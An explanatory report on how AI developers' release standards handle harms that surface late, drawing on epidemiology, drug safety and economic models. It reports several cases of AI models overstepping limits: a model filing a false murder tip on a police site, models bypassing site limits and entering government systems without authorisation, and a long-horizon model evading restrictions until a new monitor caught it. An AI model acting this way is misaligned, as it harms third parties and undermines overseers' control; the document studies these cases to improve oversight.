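# How AI Developers' Release Standards Respond to Harms That Surface Long After Deployment

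## Release decisions and why some harms appear late

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. A release decision is a company's choice of whether, when and to whom to offer a model. A release standard is the set of conditions the company says a model must meet before more people get access to it. A safety review checks the model against those conditions and recommends release, delay or limits. The review uses only evidence from before the release, but some harms appear only after months of use, and others are recorded in logs but go unnoticed until someone reads them. A model can therefore pass a review done in good faith and still cause harm that nobody had a test for.

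### Who decides, and on what evidence

Developers mostly decide for themselves whether to release a model. Outside bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test new models, but the Kenyan broadcaster KBC noted in September 2026 that this testing is voluntary. KBC was reporting on OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that browses the web and operates apps by itself. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It fell short on staying within its scope and authorisation, and on how it told users what work it had done. KBC called the decision a rare instance of a major developer pulling a release over safety.

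Developers publish much of their evidence in a system card, a document that accompanies the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fast model, covers its safeguards, its behavior when working autonomously, its tendency to find shortcuts through tests, and its potential to help someone make dangerous weapons. Such results are often mixed. Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, answered more factual questions correctly than its predecessor but also gave slightly more wrong answers, and that it yielded more often under pressure to say something it believed false. Only a blocking evaluation, a test whose failure stops a release, can decide the matter by itself. For other results, someone has to weigh the gains against the losses.

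The people who decide who can examine a model, or the evidence about its risks, usually work for the developer. Anthropic gives its unredacted reports on severe risks to an internal Stress-Testing Team and other technical staff, and promises them to some external reviewers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral "staged release board" outside the developer choose who gets early access to a model. Auditors who depend on the developer for access may worry about losing it if they publish unflattering results.

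### The stages of release

A model normally reaches people in steps, starting with internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that this step is already risky, because thieves can steal an unreleased model, employees can misuse it, and the model can pursue unintended goals on the company's own machines. A test that comes after internal use has begun prevents none of these harms. Some models never go beyond internal use. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes a model that Anthropic intends for internal use only and that is somewhat more capable than the company's Mythos 5.

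The developer next gives limited access to chosen testers or customers. At general release, anyone can use the model through an app or an API (an interface that lets other software call the model). The model stays on the developer's servers at both stages, so the developer can monitor its use, restrict it, or replace the model with an earlier version (a rollback).

Publishing open weights removes that option. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without the developer's knowledge or consent. METR observes that taking a model off an API ends the risk from outside users, but the risk from possession of the weights lasts as long as somebody holds them. Safety training offers limited protection because a holder of the weights can train it away, for as little as 200 dollars according to *Why we should regulate AI before development*,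 an article from the think tank Centre for Future Generations. Weights can also become public unintentionally. Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Staged release means releasing an AI system in deliberate steps, with a check between them. How much a check can find depends on how long the harm takes to surface.

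### The parts of harm lag

Harm lag is the time between a model's release and the point when people understand its harm well enough to act on it. Changing the release standard takes more time, and until it changes, developers judge new models by the old one. The full delay, from release to revised standard, has five parts.

1. The harm takes time to develop: someone who hands every difficult decision to a chatbot may be no worse at deciding after a week and a good deal worse after a year.
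2. The developer takes time to detect it: Anthropic needed more than two months to find a false murder tip that its own model had sent to the police.
3. Someone must connect it to the model: a doctor treating a patient for delusions has to learn that the patient talked to a chatbot, and which one, before the case counts as evidence about any model.
4. The finding must reach the public: OpenAI's models entered Australian government systems without authorisation in June 2026, and the company disclosed it in September, KBC reported.
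5. The release standard must change: a developer that discovers its chatbot flatters people still has to build a test for flattery and choose the score that blocks a release.

On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 entered a false tip in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It was working through an automated Anthropic task that involved inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone in the area who matched "the description". The page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, and the model left the name and contact fields blank. Anthropic's instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms.

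Anthropic found a false tip by its AI model in an unsolved Philadelphia murder on 28 September, 72 days after the tip was made, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. It told the police on 7 October and published a report on 9 October, 83 days after the tip. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The model and its system card had come out in October 2025, about eleven months before Anthropic found the failure.

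The damage was slight because the site's filter marked the tip as spam and no investigator received it. The case is instructive because little prevented Anthropic from finding the harm sooner. The harm needed no time to develop, and Anthropic had a transcript of the session that identified the model beyond doubt. But nothing had crashed, and no written rule had triggered an alert. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reported that the police knew nothing of the tip until Anthropic told them, so they could not have raised an alarm either. Once Anthropic knew, it stopped the automated process and added a validation step for future tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. It also cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations.

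At the other extreme, some harms are obvious as soon as they occur. CFG recalls that people found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its public launch. These workarounds, called jailbreaks, have almost no lag because the person who finds one knows at once that it worked and can prove it with a single conversation.

Some harms appear late because they develop gradually, and others because nobody notices them when they happen. Dependence, delusion and loss of skill build up over many conversations, any one of which may look harmless. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI over its GPT-4o model allege gradual injuries of this kind. Reading today's logs more carefully has limited value for these harms because part of the harm has not happened yet. It would help more with an unnoticed intrusion, which is complete within hours. The earliest of several break-ins by Claude models during security tests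 dates from April 2026, and Anthropic began the review that found them on 23 July.

### Two doctrines

One way a release standard can deal with harms nobody has seen yet is to require proof of safety before release. Nuclear regulators quantify the ways a reactor core could fail, and drug regulators want trials that measure a medicine's benefits and side effects against indicators fixed beforehand. CFG would go further with AI and have states require safety guarantees before a company even develops the riskiest systems, because a dangerous model can leak or be stolen even if its maker never releases it.

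It is hard to know what would count as proof that a model is safe to release. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, uses the example of AI helping someone build a biological weapon. Estimating that risk would require knowing which actors AI would help, with which weapons, and by how much, and there are no past cases to count. Good answers may be out of reach until models that clearly pose the danger exist, and mature risk management could take decades. He concludes that companies should publish rough safety policies early and keep revising them, much as they do with products. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.) His argument concerns safety policies more than models, but anyone who asks for proof before a release faces the same lack of evidence.

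The second idea is to release gradually and learn from use. Critics object first that the public bears the risk. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from AI, called the approach "reckless experimenting on the public" in an interview for *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). Drug trials also experiment on people, but on fewer of them and with their consent.

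Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that the method works best when releases are frequent and each differs little from the last, but that a new AI system may differ a lot. To catch a delayed harm, a stage must also last long enough for the harm to appear. If a stage lasts six weeks and a harm takes five months of use to develop, the stage will end with no sign of that harm whether or not the model is safe, so a clean result provides no evidence about that harm. Solaiman found no standard length for a stage and notes that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years.

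### From GPT-2 to "iterative deployment"

OpenAI has followed the second doctrine longer than most. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a text generator, and withheld the full version because it feared malicious use. Some researchers thought the fear was overblown or a publicity stunt. Over the next nine months the company published four sizes of the model, and it studied risks and benefits between releases. Its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes this process. Partners at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the output of the three larger sizes.

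| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The last step added only 0.19 points, compared with 0.65 for the step before, and OpenAI wrote that the small increase made it more inclined to release the largest model. Under any standard that compares each model with the previous one, such increases can add up, here to 0.84 points, without any single one looking like a reason to stop.

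In August OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, might change its plans for the largest model, but it did not say how much of either would be enough. By November another partner had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, though the company had earlier said that a usable detector would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. OpenAI released the model anyway, citing "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and conceding that it could not be aware of all threats. Because it had published the weights at every stage, it had limited means of learning about such threats.

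With GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI kept the weights and offered access through an API, at first to a small group. It now staged the release by adding users, and it could see misuse and cut it off. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) says the company had worried most about political influence campaigns and had capped the length of outputs to hinder them. The caps had little effect on violations, and the company stopped hundreds of actors attempting a much wider range of misuse, including spam for dubious medical products. This is good evidence that developers can learn from use, at least where the misuse passes through their own servers.

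By 2025 the practice had become a principle called iterative deployment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that AI progresses continuously, so developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It attributes the caution over GPT-2 to an older view that powerful AI would arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who took part in the GPT-2 discussions, disputed this account. Nolan reports his reply that the release had been incremental, with lessons shared at each step, and had foreshadowed iterative deployment. Brundage was troubled by the burden of proof he read into the essay, under which a company keeps shipping unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. That burden would be nearly impossible to meet in time for harms that develop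 slowly.

OpenAI has since borrowed from the other doctrine. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company now writes "safety cases", explicit arguments that a step is safe, before certain training runs that it expects to raise a model's abilities sharply, according to Business Today's *'No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness'*. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* summarises the company's November proposal that developers show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman still defends iterative deployment. He argued that month that contact with reality is the only known way to make the technology safe, according to *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

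OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the method working as intended. During limited internal use of a model built to run for very long periods, staff saw it get around restrictions in ways that no existing evaluation had captured. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added a monitor that checks a whole course of action instead of single steps. When it replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct. OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor, so it restored limited access. All of those failures happened within single sessions, in records that OpenAI held. The same stage would not have revealed a dependence that takes a year of ordinary conversation to form.

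## Estimating harm that has not yet shown itself

If a harm takes a year to develop, people who started using a product last month cannot have suffered it yet. They still count as users when a company divides known harms by total users, so the rate is too low. The error grows with how fast the product gains users and how long the harm takes to surface. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how deadly a new disease is, and most of the corrections below come from them.

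### Why a growing product looks safer than it is

Suppose a chatbot harms a fraction p of everyone who ever uses it, and each harm comes to light a fixed time L after the person's first use. The number of people who have ever used it, N, grows at a steady rate g, so N(t) = N(0) × e^(gt). Everyone whose harm is known at time t had joined by time t − L, so there are p × N(t − L) known harms. Dividing by the current number of users gives:

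harms so far / users so far = p × N(t − L) / N(t) = p × e^(−gL)

For a growing product e^(−gL) is less than one, so the observed rate is always below the true one.

If the number of users doubles every 8 months and the lag is 12 months, g is ln 2 / 8, or about 0.087 a month, and e^(−gL) is about 0.354. The true rate is therefore about 2.8 times the observed one. Counting doublings gives the same number more quickly, because 12 months contain 1.5 doublings and 2^1.5 is about 2.8.

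With a million users and a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the company would know of about 35 harms and calculate a rate of 1 in 28,000. Another 65 current users would be harmed over the next 12 months. If sign-ups stopped today, the observed rate would nearly triple in that time even though the product hadn't changed, and the company might wrongly blame its newest model.

The table gives the number by which a company should multiply its observed rate.

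| Users double every | 3-month lag | 6-month lag | 12-month lag | 24-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |
| 8 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 24 months | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |

The error also distorts comparisons between products. With a 12-month lag, a product whose use doubles every four months looks almost six times as safe as an equally harmful one whose use doubles every two years.

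Doubling every 8 months is realistic for a successful chatbot. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for ChatGPT's weekly users: 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025. The number doubled about every 9 months over the whole period, and every 7 months during 2025. Weekly users are only a proxy, because the formula needs the number of people who have ever used the product.

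The formula assumes that growth is steady, the lag is the same for everyone, late joiners run the same risk as early ones, the model does not change, and somebody notices every harm and connects it to the product. It also ignores how long people stay. If most people quit within a week and the harm takes a year of regular use, the company should count only those who kept using the product.

Steady growth is the easiest assumption to drop, because a company with irregular growth can divide today's known harms by the number of users it had one lag ago.

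### How epidemiologists correct early death rates

The case-fatality risk is the probability that someone who catches a disease dies of it. During a growing epidemic, many recent patients will die but have not died yet, so dividing deaths by cases gives too low a figure. *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* (Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which cases double every two weeks and deaths are reported three weeks after the cases. Three weeks is one and a half doublings, so the estimate is too low by a factor of 2.8. The simplest remedy is to count only patients whom doctors have followed long enough to know the outcome, though there may be very few of them early in an epidemic.

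Nishiura, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2009), in *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases*, keep all the cases and estimate the share, u, whose outcome would be known by now. They then correct the crude death rate by dividing it by u. With a fixed lag, u is the e^(−gL) derived above. When lags vary, u is the average of e^(−gs) over all possible lags s. If the lags follow an exponential distribution with mean T, in which short lags are common and very long ones rare, u is 1/(1 + gT).

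For a 12-month mean lag and users doubling every 8 months, u is then 0.49, and the true rate is 2.0 times the observed one instead of 2.8. The multiplier is smaller because the harms that now appear early add more to the observed count than the very late ones take away. *Delay-Adjusted Age-Specific COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates in a High Testing Setting* uses a formula that also handles lags between these two cases, u = (1 + gTv²)^(−1/v²), where v is the standard deviation of the lags divided by their mean. If v is 0.5, the true rate is 2.5 times the observed one.

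T, the mean lag, is hard to estimate because the first cases reported mostly have short lags. A company that averages those lags will underestimate T. If it put T at 4 months when it was really 12, it would multiply its observed rate by 1.3 instead of 2.0.

Nishiura and colleagues tested their method on the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong, where the final death rate is known. The mean time from first symptoms to death was 35.9 days. Using only data up to 27 March, early in the outbreak, they estimated that 18.1% of patients would die, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.5% to 28.1%. The final figure was 17.2%. The method's estimates were too high in the earliest days of the outbreak, when there was little data.

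The researchers also applied the correction to the 2009 influenza pandemic. By 1 May the United States had 399 confirmed cases and 2 deaths, a crude fatality rate of 0.50%. The corrected estimate was 1.23%, but other plausible assumptions about the lag between illness and death gave estimates from 0.81% to 4.48%. Two deaths were too few to estimate that lag reliably, so the researchers used earlier H1N1 data. A developer worried about a new kind of psychological dependence has no data from an earlier outbreak to use, and it would also have to report a range.

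The same idea works when growth is irregular. *A novel method to monitor COVID-19 fatality rate in real-time* describes a version that weights each day's new cases by the share of their eventual deaths that should have happened by now. Suppose 100,000 people joined a chatbot 18 months ago, 300,000 joined 9 months ago and 600,000 joined last month, and that 100% of eventual harms show up within 18 months, 60% within 9 months and 5% within one month. The chatbot has a million users, but its record is equivalent to following only 100,000 + 180,000 + 30,000 = 310,000 users for long enough to see all the eventual harms. This number is its matured exposure, the amount of use that began long enough ago for a slow harm to have appeared by now.

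### Harms that nobody reports

If only a share q of harms reaches the company, the observed rate falls further, to p × q × e^(−gL). Drug regulators rely heavily on voluntary reports from doctors and patients, and *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that these systems miss more than 90% of serious reactions. If chatbot users reported 10% of harms, the company would receive only 3 or 4 reports of the 35 harms in the earlier example. It would calculate a rate of about 1 in 280,000 when the true rate was 1 in 10,000.

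Selective reporting can also push an estimate up. Lipsitch and colleagues note that people with mild illness often never see a doctor, so the death rate is higher among recorded patients than among everyone infected. Public databases of AI incidents, which draw on news stories, have a similar slant. Mengesha and colleagues note that these databases over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow, diffuse ones. Someone who relied on such a database could overestimate how bad the typical harm is while missing most of the harms.

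A rising number of reports is hard to interpret for the same reason. It can mean that the product has become more harmful, that more people use it, or that journalists have started looking. Mengesha and colleagues try to separate these explanations for American conversations in which people seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate that such conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. They also estimate that the share in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it fell from 60% to about a third, while the number rose from 2.4 million to 4 million.

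These figures are rough because the researchers had to apply OpenAI's data on ChatGPT to every other chatbot. The figures also count bad responses, which anyone with the transcript can see immediately. An injury that develops over the following months would still appear only after a delay.

### What a clean record can show

A company that knows of no harms has no rate to correct, but it can still work out how large the true rate might be. If each of n people independently runs a risk p, the chance that none of them is harmed is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit on the risk, which is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

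*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule of three for samples above 30 and warns against reading "zero events detected" as proof of safety. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard the researchers looked, how many people they studied and for how long. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If a million users have had no known harm, the upper limit on the risk is 1 in 333,000. If 20,000 of them are teenagers, the limit for teenagers is about 1 in 6,700.

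In the rule of three, n should include only users who joined long enough ago for the harm to have appeared. If the number of users doubles every 8 months and the harm takes 12 months to appear, only about 354,000 of the million users count, so the upper limit on the rate of harm is 1 in 118,000. If the company also hears of only one harm in ten, the limit rises to about 1 in 12,000. Without these corrections, the rule would imply that at most 3 of the million users will come to harm, but with them, the same clean record is compatible with 85. A company that relaxes its release standard because nothing has gone wrong may therefore have much less evidence than one would expect from its user numbers.

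Nishiura and colleagues made this correction for 42 American influenza cases in April 2009, when none had died. It raised the upper limit on the death rate from about 7% under the plain rule to 21.2%, because only about 13 of the 42 cases had in effect run their course.

The rule of three works for harms that people can trace to the product, such as a chatbot giving instructions for a poison. It does not work for harms that are common anyway, such as depression or job loss, because some users will always suffer them and the number of events is never zero. The only way to find out whether the product adds to that number is to compare users with similar people who do not use it.

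### Small tests and fast releases

A company can easily miss rare harms when it tests a model before release. Suppose a model seriously harms 1 user in 100,000, or about 1,000 people if 100 million use it. If the company tests it on 10,000 people, the chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or 9.5%. The chance of seeing at least two, which might make someone suspect a pattern, is under 0.5%. The company would need about 300,000 testers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

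That calculation applies to a harm that appears immediately. If a harm takes longer to develop than the test lasts, adding testers does not help, because none of their use is observed for long enough to reveal it.

Frequent releases create the same problem after launch. If a company replaces its model every two months and a harm takes 12 months to surface, the company will have shipped six successors by the time evidence on the first model arrives. With the growth assumed above, about 65% of the company's users will have joined in the meantime. Each model will be replaced before this harm can surface, so any long clean record will come from earlier models. How far that record applies to the current model depends on how similar the models are. Replaying old conversations through a new model can give earlier evidence, but only about faults that show in its replies.

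It also becomes hard to tell which model caused the harm. Someone who starts in January and is dependent by the following January has used six models in turn, and that person's history cannot show which one caused the dependence. Comparing people who joined at different times might separate the models' effects, because those who joined after the company retired a model never used it.

### How long drug harms take to surface

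Medicines have the longest record of harms that appear after approval. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) tracked all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010, following them until February 2017. They counted withdrawals over safety, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label), and FDA safety communications. Of the 222 drugs, 71 (32%) had at least one of these events. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, and the middle half of the delays ran from 2.5 to 6.0 years.

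Few of these events meant that the drug should never have reached the market. Of the 123 events, 3 were withdrawals, 61 were boxed warnings and 59 were safety communications. The 4.2 years include the time the harm took to develop, the time doctors took to notice it and the time the FDA took to decide what to do. A company that releases a model every two months would release about 25 models in that time.

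Events were 1.9 times as frequent among drugs that the FDA approved close to its decision deadline, and 2.2 times as frequent among those with accelerated approval, which lets some drugs reach patients on earlier evidence. Events were less than half as frequent among drugs reviewed in under 200 days. Reviewers may make mistakes when they hurry to meet a deadline, and easy cases may take less time to review, but a study of this design cannot establish either explanation.

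The share of products with a "safety problem" depends heavily on what researchers count as one, and the same would be true of AI models. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a later study, covers 52 cancer drugs approved from 2011 to 2020. Of these, 36 (69%) had some later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. That rate looks much worse than the earlier findings, but this study also counted ordinary additions to the warnings on the label, which 33 of the drugs received. Only 6 got a boxed warning, and 2 left the market for safety reasons.

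### Vioxx

Much of a long delay can come from people failing to act on evidence, as happened with the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib). The FDA approved it in May 1999. According to the FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers*, the safety data then covered about 5,000 patients and showed no increased risk of heart attack or stroke. In 2000 a trial called VIGOR found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. The prevailing explanation was that naproxen protected the heart.

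Vioxx's manufacturer, Merck, withdrew the drug in September 2004 after another trial, APPROVe, compared it with a placebo and found the same danger. More than 80 million people had taken it. *Rofecoxib caused excess heart disease* (Mayor, 2005) reported an estimate that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

Evidence that Vioxx (rofecoxib) raised the risk of heart attack existed years before the drug was withdrawn. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) pooled the trials in the order their results became available. By the end of 2000, they covered 20,742 patients and 52 heart attacks, and patients on Vioxx had 2.3 times the risk of those in the comparison groups (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). Naproxen's protective effect was far too small to explain the VIGOR result. The interval is wide, and the researchers already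 knew which drug and which harm to look at, but this evidence was available 19 months after approval, and the drug stayed on sale for another 45 months.

Merck argued in court that the risk from Vioxx began only after 18 months of use, so short courses were safe. It relied partly on the APPROVe report in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), which had put the start of the increase at 18 months. The journal corrected the report in June 2006. According to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Medical Journal Issues Vioxx Study Correction* (2006), a statistical error by Merck had undermined the evidence for the 18-month threshold. NEJM (2006) reported that the journal's consultant had concluded that nobody could infer from the data that a shorter course was safe.

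The final analysis of the trial, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), counted 59 heart attacks, strokes and related deaths in the Vioxx group and 34 in the placebo group. The ratio did not change substantially over time, which fits a risk present from early on. With so few events, a difference takes a long time to show even if it starts on the first day. An AI developer that first sees clear signs of a harm in the 18th month therefore should not conclude that its users were safe for the first 17.

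Moslemzadeh and colleagues asked how soon ordinary medical records could have revealed the danger of Vioxx. They studied British patients who had taken the drug and later had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. In one analysis, they compared each patient's use of the drug in the three months before the event with the same patient's use in earlier periods, which kept lasting differences between people from affecting the result. This analysis showed a significant risk two years after the drug's launch, while a more conventional comparison with similar patients who had no such event took three years.

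The faster method overstates the risk when use of a drug is growing, because patients are then more likely to be taking it just before their heart attack than a year earlier, even if the drug does no harm. Its estimate after two years was almost four times the normal risk, but over the whole five years it was only 1.8 times. A chatbot developer copying the study would have to correct for its own growth and would need medical records as well as its usage logs.

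## Deciding whether to release now or wait

A company that suspects its model could cause delayed harm can release it anyway, hold it back, or give it to a small group first. Holding it back deprives users of whatever good the model would do, so waiting needs to bring some benefit, such as new evidence or time for people to prepare. Economists disagree about how much a company can learn by waiting because they disagree about whether anyone can learn about the harm without using the product.

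### The argument for waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which every sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. At the start, nobody knows whether the new technology will turn out to have harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If a disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors cannot switch back to the old one. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so a society that waits grows more confident that none is coming.

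Before any disaster, a sector should adopt the new technology only if:

αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − h) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − g)]

N and O are the quality of the new and old technologies, which grow at rates g and h. The new technology produces αN in this sector, and after a disaster it also does δN of damage. The left side is the extra output from adopting today. The right side is the expected loss from being stuck with the new technology after a disaster. It is the product of the probability that a disaster is coming (μ), the rate at which it would arrive (λ), the chance that the sector cannot switch back (η) and the size of the loss. The loss is the old technology's future output plus the damage in excess of what the new technology produces, both discounted at rate ρ.

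If switching back is always possible, η is zero, which makes the right side zero. The sector should then adopt the new technology as soon as it outperforms the old one, because only irreversibility justifies waiting in this model.

Faster growth can justify slower adoption because it also increases future damage. With a discount rate of 4%, the formula multiplies today's excess damage by 71 if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and by 500 if it grows at 3.8%. Faster growth raises the benefits too, but most of them come so far in the future that a few years' delay matters little. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, full adoption should take about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one.

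Those figures illustrate the mechanism but are poor forecasts. In the example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance of disaster, which they chose by doubling the median answer to a survey question about existential risk. They also assume that damage is at least as large as the new technology's output. When damage is smaller than output, the result reverses, and faster growth is a reason to adopt the technology faster.

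### Gans's reply

Acemoglu and Lensman assume, for simplicity, that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology, though they acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning. The economist Joshua Gans shows how much depends on this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). His model has two periods. If the technology is harmful, the probability of discovering this in the first period equals the share of potential users who have it. If nobody has it, nobody learns anything, and the decision in the second period is the same as in the first.

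Suppose the technology brings each user a benefit of b in each period and, if it is harmful, damage of d. Without any learning, release is worthwhile if the probability of harm, μ, is below b/d. If people learn from use and the release is reversible, Gans's payoffs give a higher limit:

μ < (1 + β)b / (d + βb)

Here β is the weight on the second period. If b is 1, d is 4 and both periods count equally, the limit rises from 25% to 40%. A decision-maker who puts the chance of harm at 35% should therefore release the technology, even though the first period brings an expected loss. If it proves harmful, the loss ends after one period, and if it proves safe, the benefit continues.

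This argument is weaker, but still holds, when a release can never be scaled back. With the same payoffs, someone who puts the chance of harm at 20% should start by releasing to two-thirds of potential users, and someone who puts it at 28% should start with 43%. If no learning were possible, the first should release to everyone and the second to nobody.

The table shows how learning changes the best size of the first release. An optimist here is someone who would release the technology even with no prospect of learning more, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

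| How people learn of the harm | Reversible release | Irreversible release |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Larger | Smaller for an optimist, larger or unchanged for a pessimist |
| With time, even without use | No change | Smaller for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

### Three releases

A chatbot update on the company's own servers fits Gans's argument best because the company can restore the old version within hours, and ordinary conversations reveal faults that its tests missed. But a rollback does nothing for someone who has already acted on bad advice. Habits can also make a technically reversible release hard to undo. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which might stay in use even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

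A slow psychological harm fits neither model well. Gans is right that it can be discovered only through use, since no laboratory test reproduces a year of conversation. But his model assumes that the evidence arrives before the next decision. If a harm takes a year to surface, a release to 100 million people reveals it no sooner than a release to 100,000, and exposes a thousand times as many people in the meantime. A company can also learn by waiting if an earlier, similar model is already in use, because evidence from its users accumulates while the new model is held back, much as Acemoglu and Lensman assume.

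The case for waiting is much stronger with open weights. Nobody can recall published weights, so η is effectively 1. A small trial is also hard to arrange, because a single recipient can pass the weights to everyone. But the company can learn a good deal without publishing them, by offering the same model from its own servers and by hiring people to strip out the safety training and see what the model will then do. Users also lose less from the wait, since most of them can use the hosted version.

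### A worked example

In an opinion article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small-scale experiments while there is still time to limit the damage. But in the reversible version of his model, the best choice is always to release to everyone or to nobody, because each user adds the same amount of information. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles instead assume that early testers provide more information than later ones, so a limited release can be best.

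Suppose a company plans to offer a model to a million people for a year and can revise that plan after six months. Each user gains $10 per half-year. There is a 30% chance that the model is harmful, in which case it also costs each user an average of $40 per half-year. Any harm becomes apparent after six months, 50,000 users are enough to reveal it, and the company can then withdraw the model immediately.

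- If the company releases to everyone, the expected loss is $2 per user in the first half-year, or $2 million. It then withdraws the model if it is harmful. There is a 70% chance that it is safe and brings users another $10 million, so the second half-year is worth $7 million on average and the total is $5 million.
- If it releases to 50,000 people first, it loses only $100,000 in the first half-year and learns just as much. The total is $6.9 million.
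- If it waits, it learns nothing. After six months release still looks like a losing bet, so the total is zero.

The ranking depends on how much the developer learns before a full release. If laboratory tests during the first half-year were certain to expose a harmful model, waiting would be worth $7 million, slightly more than the limited release. The tests would need to catch a harmful model about 99% of the time for waiting to be the better choice. The value of the limited release also depends on early testers being especially informative. If 5% of users gave only a 5% chance of discovering the harm, as in Gans's model, a clean trial would lower the probability of harm from 30% to 29%. That is still too high to justify expanding the release after the trial, and an immediate full release would be the best choice.

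People who disagree about the risk may also disagree about the release. Someone who put the chance of harm at 20% would expect a gain even in the first half-year and would prefer a full release, worth $10 million, to a limited one, worth $8.1 million. But if there were a 50% chance that the company could not withdraw a harmful model, the same person should prefer the limited release, because it would then be worth $7.95 million and the full release $7 million.

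A company may also prefer a full release because other people bear much of the harm. If the company in the original example counted only a quarter of the damage, it would calculate an expected gain of $7 per user instead of the true expected loss of $2. Guerreiro and colleagues find that companies release too early for this reason, as do Acemoglu and Lensman.

Suppose the harm takes more or less time to surface. The company continues the trial until the harm would have shown, then offers the model to everyone for the rest of the year if it is safe. The table gives the expected value in millions of dollars.

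| Harm surfaces after | Limited release first | Full release at once | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10.45 | 9.50 | 0 |
| 6 months | 6.90 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 9 months | 3.35 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 12 months | −0.20 | −4.00 | 0 |

The limited release stops being worthwhile when the lag reaches about 11.8 months. By then the model is due for replacement, so a safe result comes too late for anyone to benefit. A longer trial could be worthwhile only if its findings also applied to the next model. Companies that replace their models every few months normally face this problem with slow harms.

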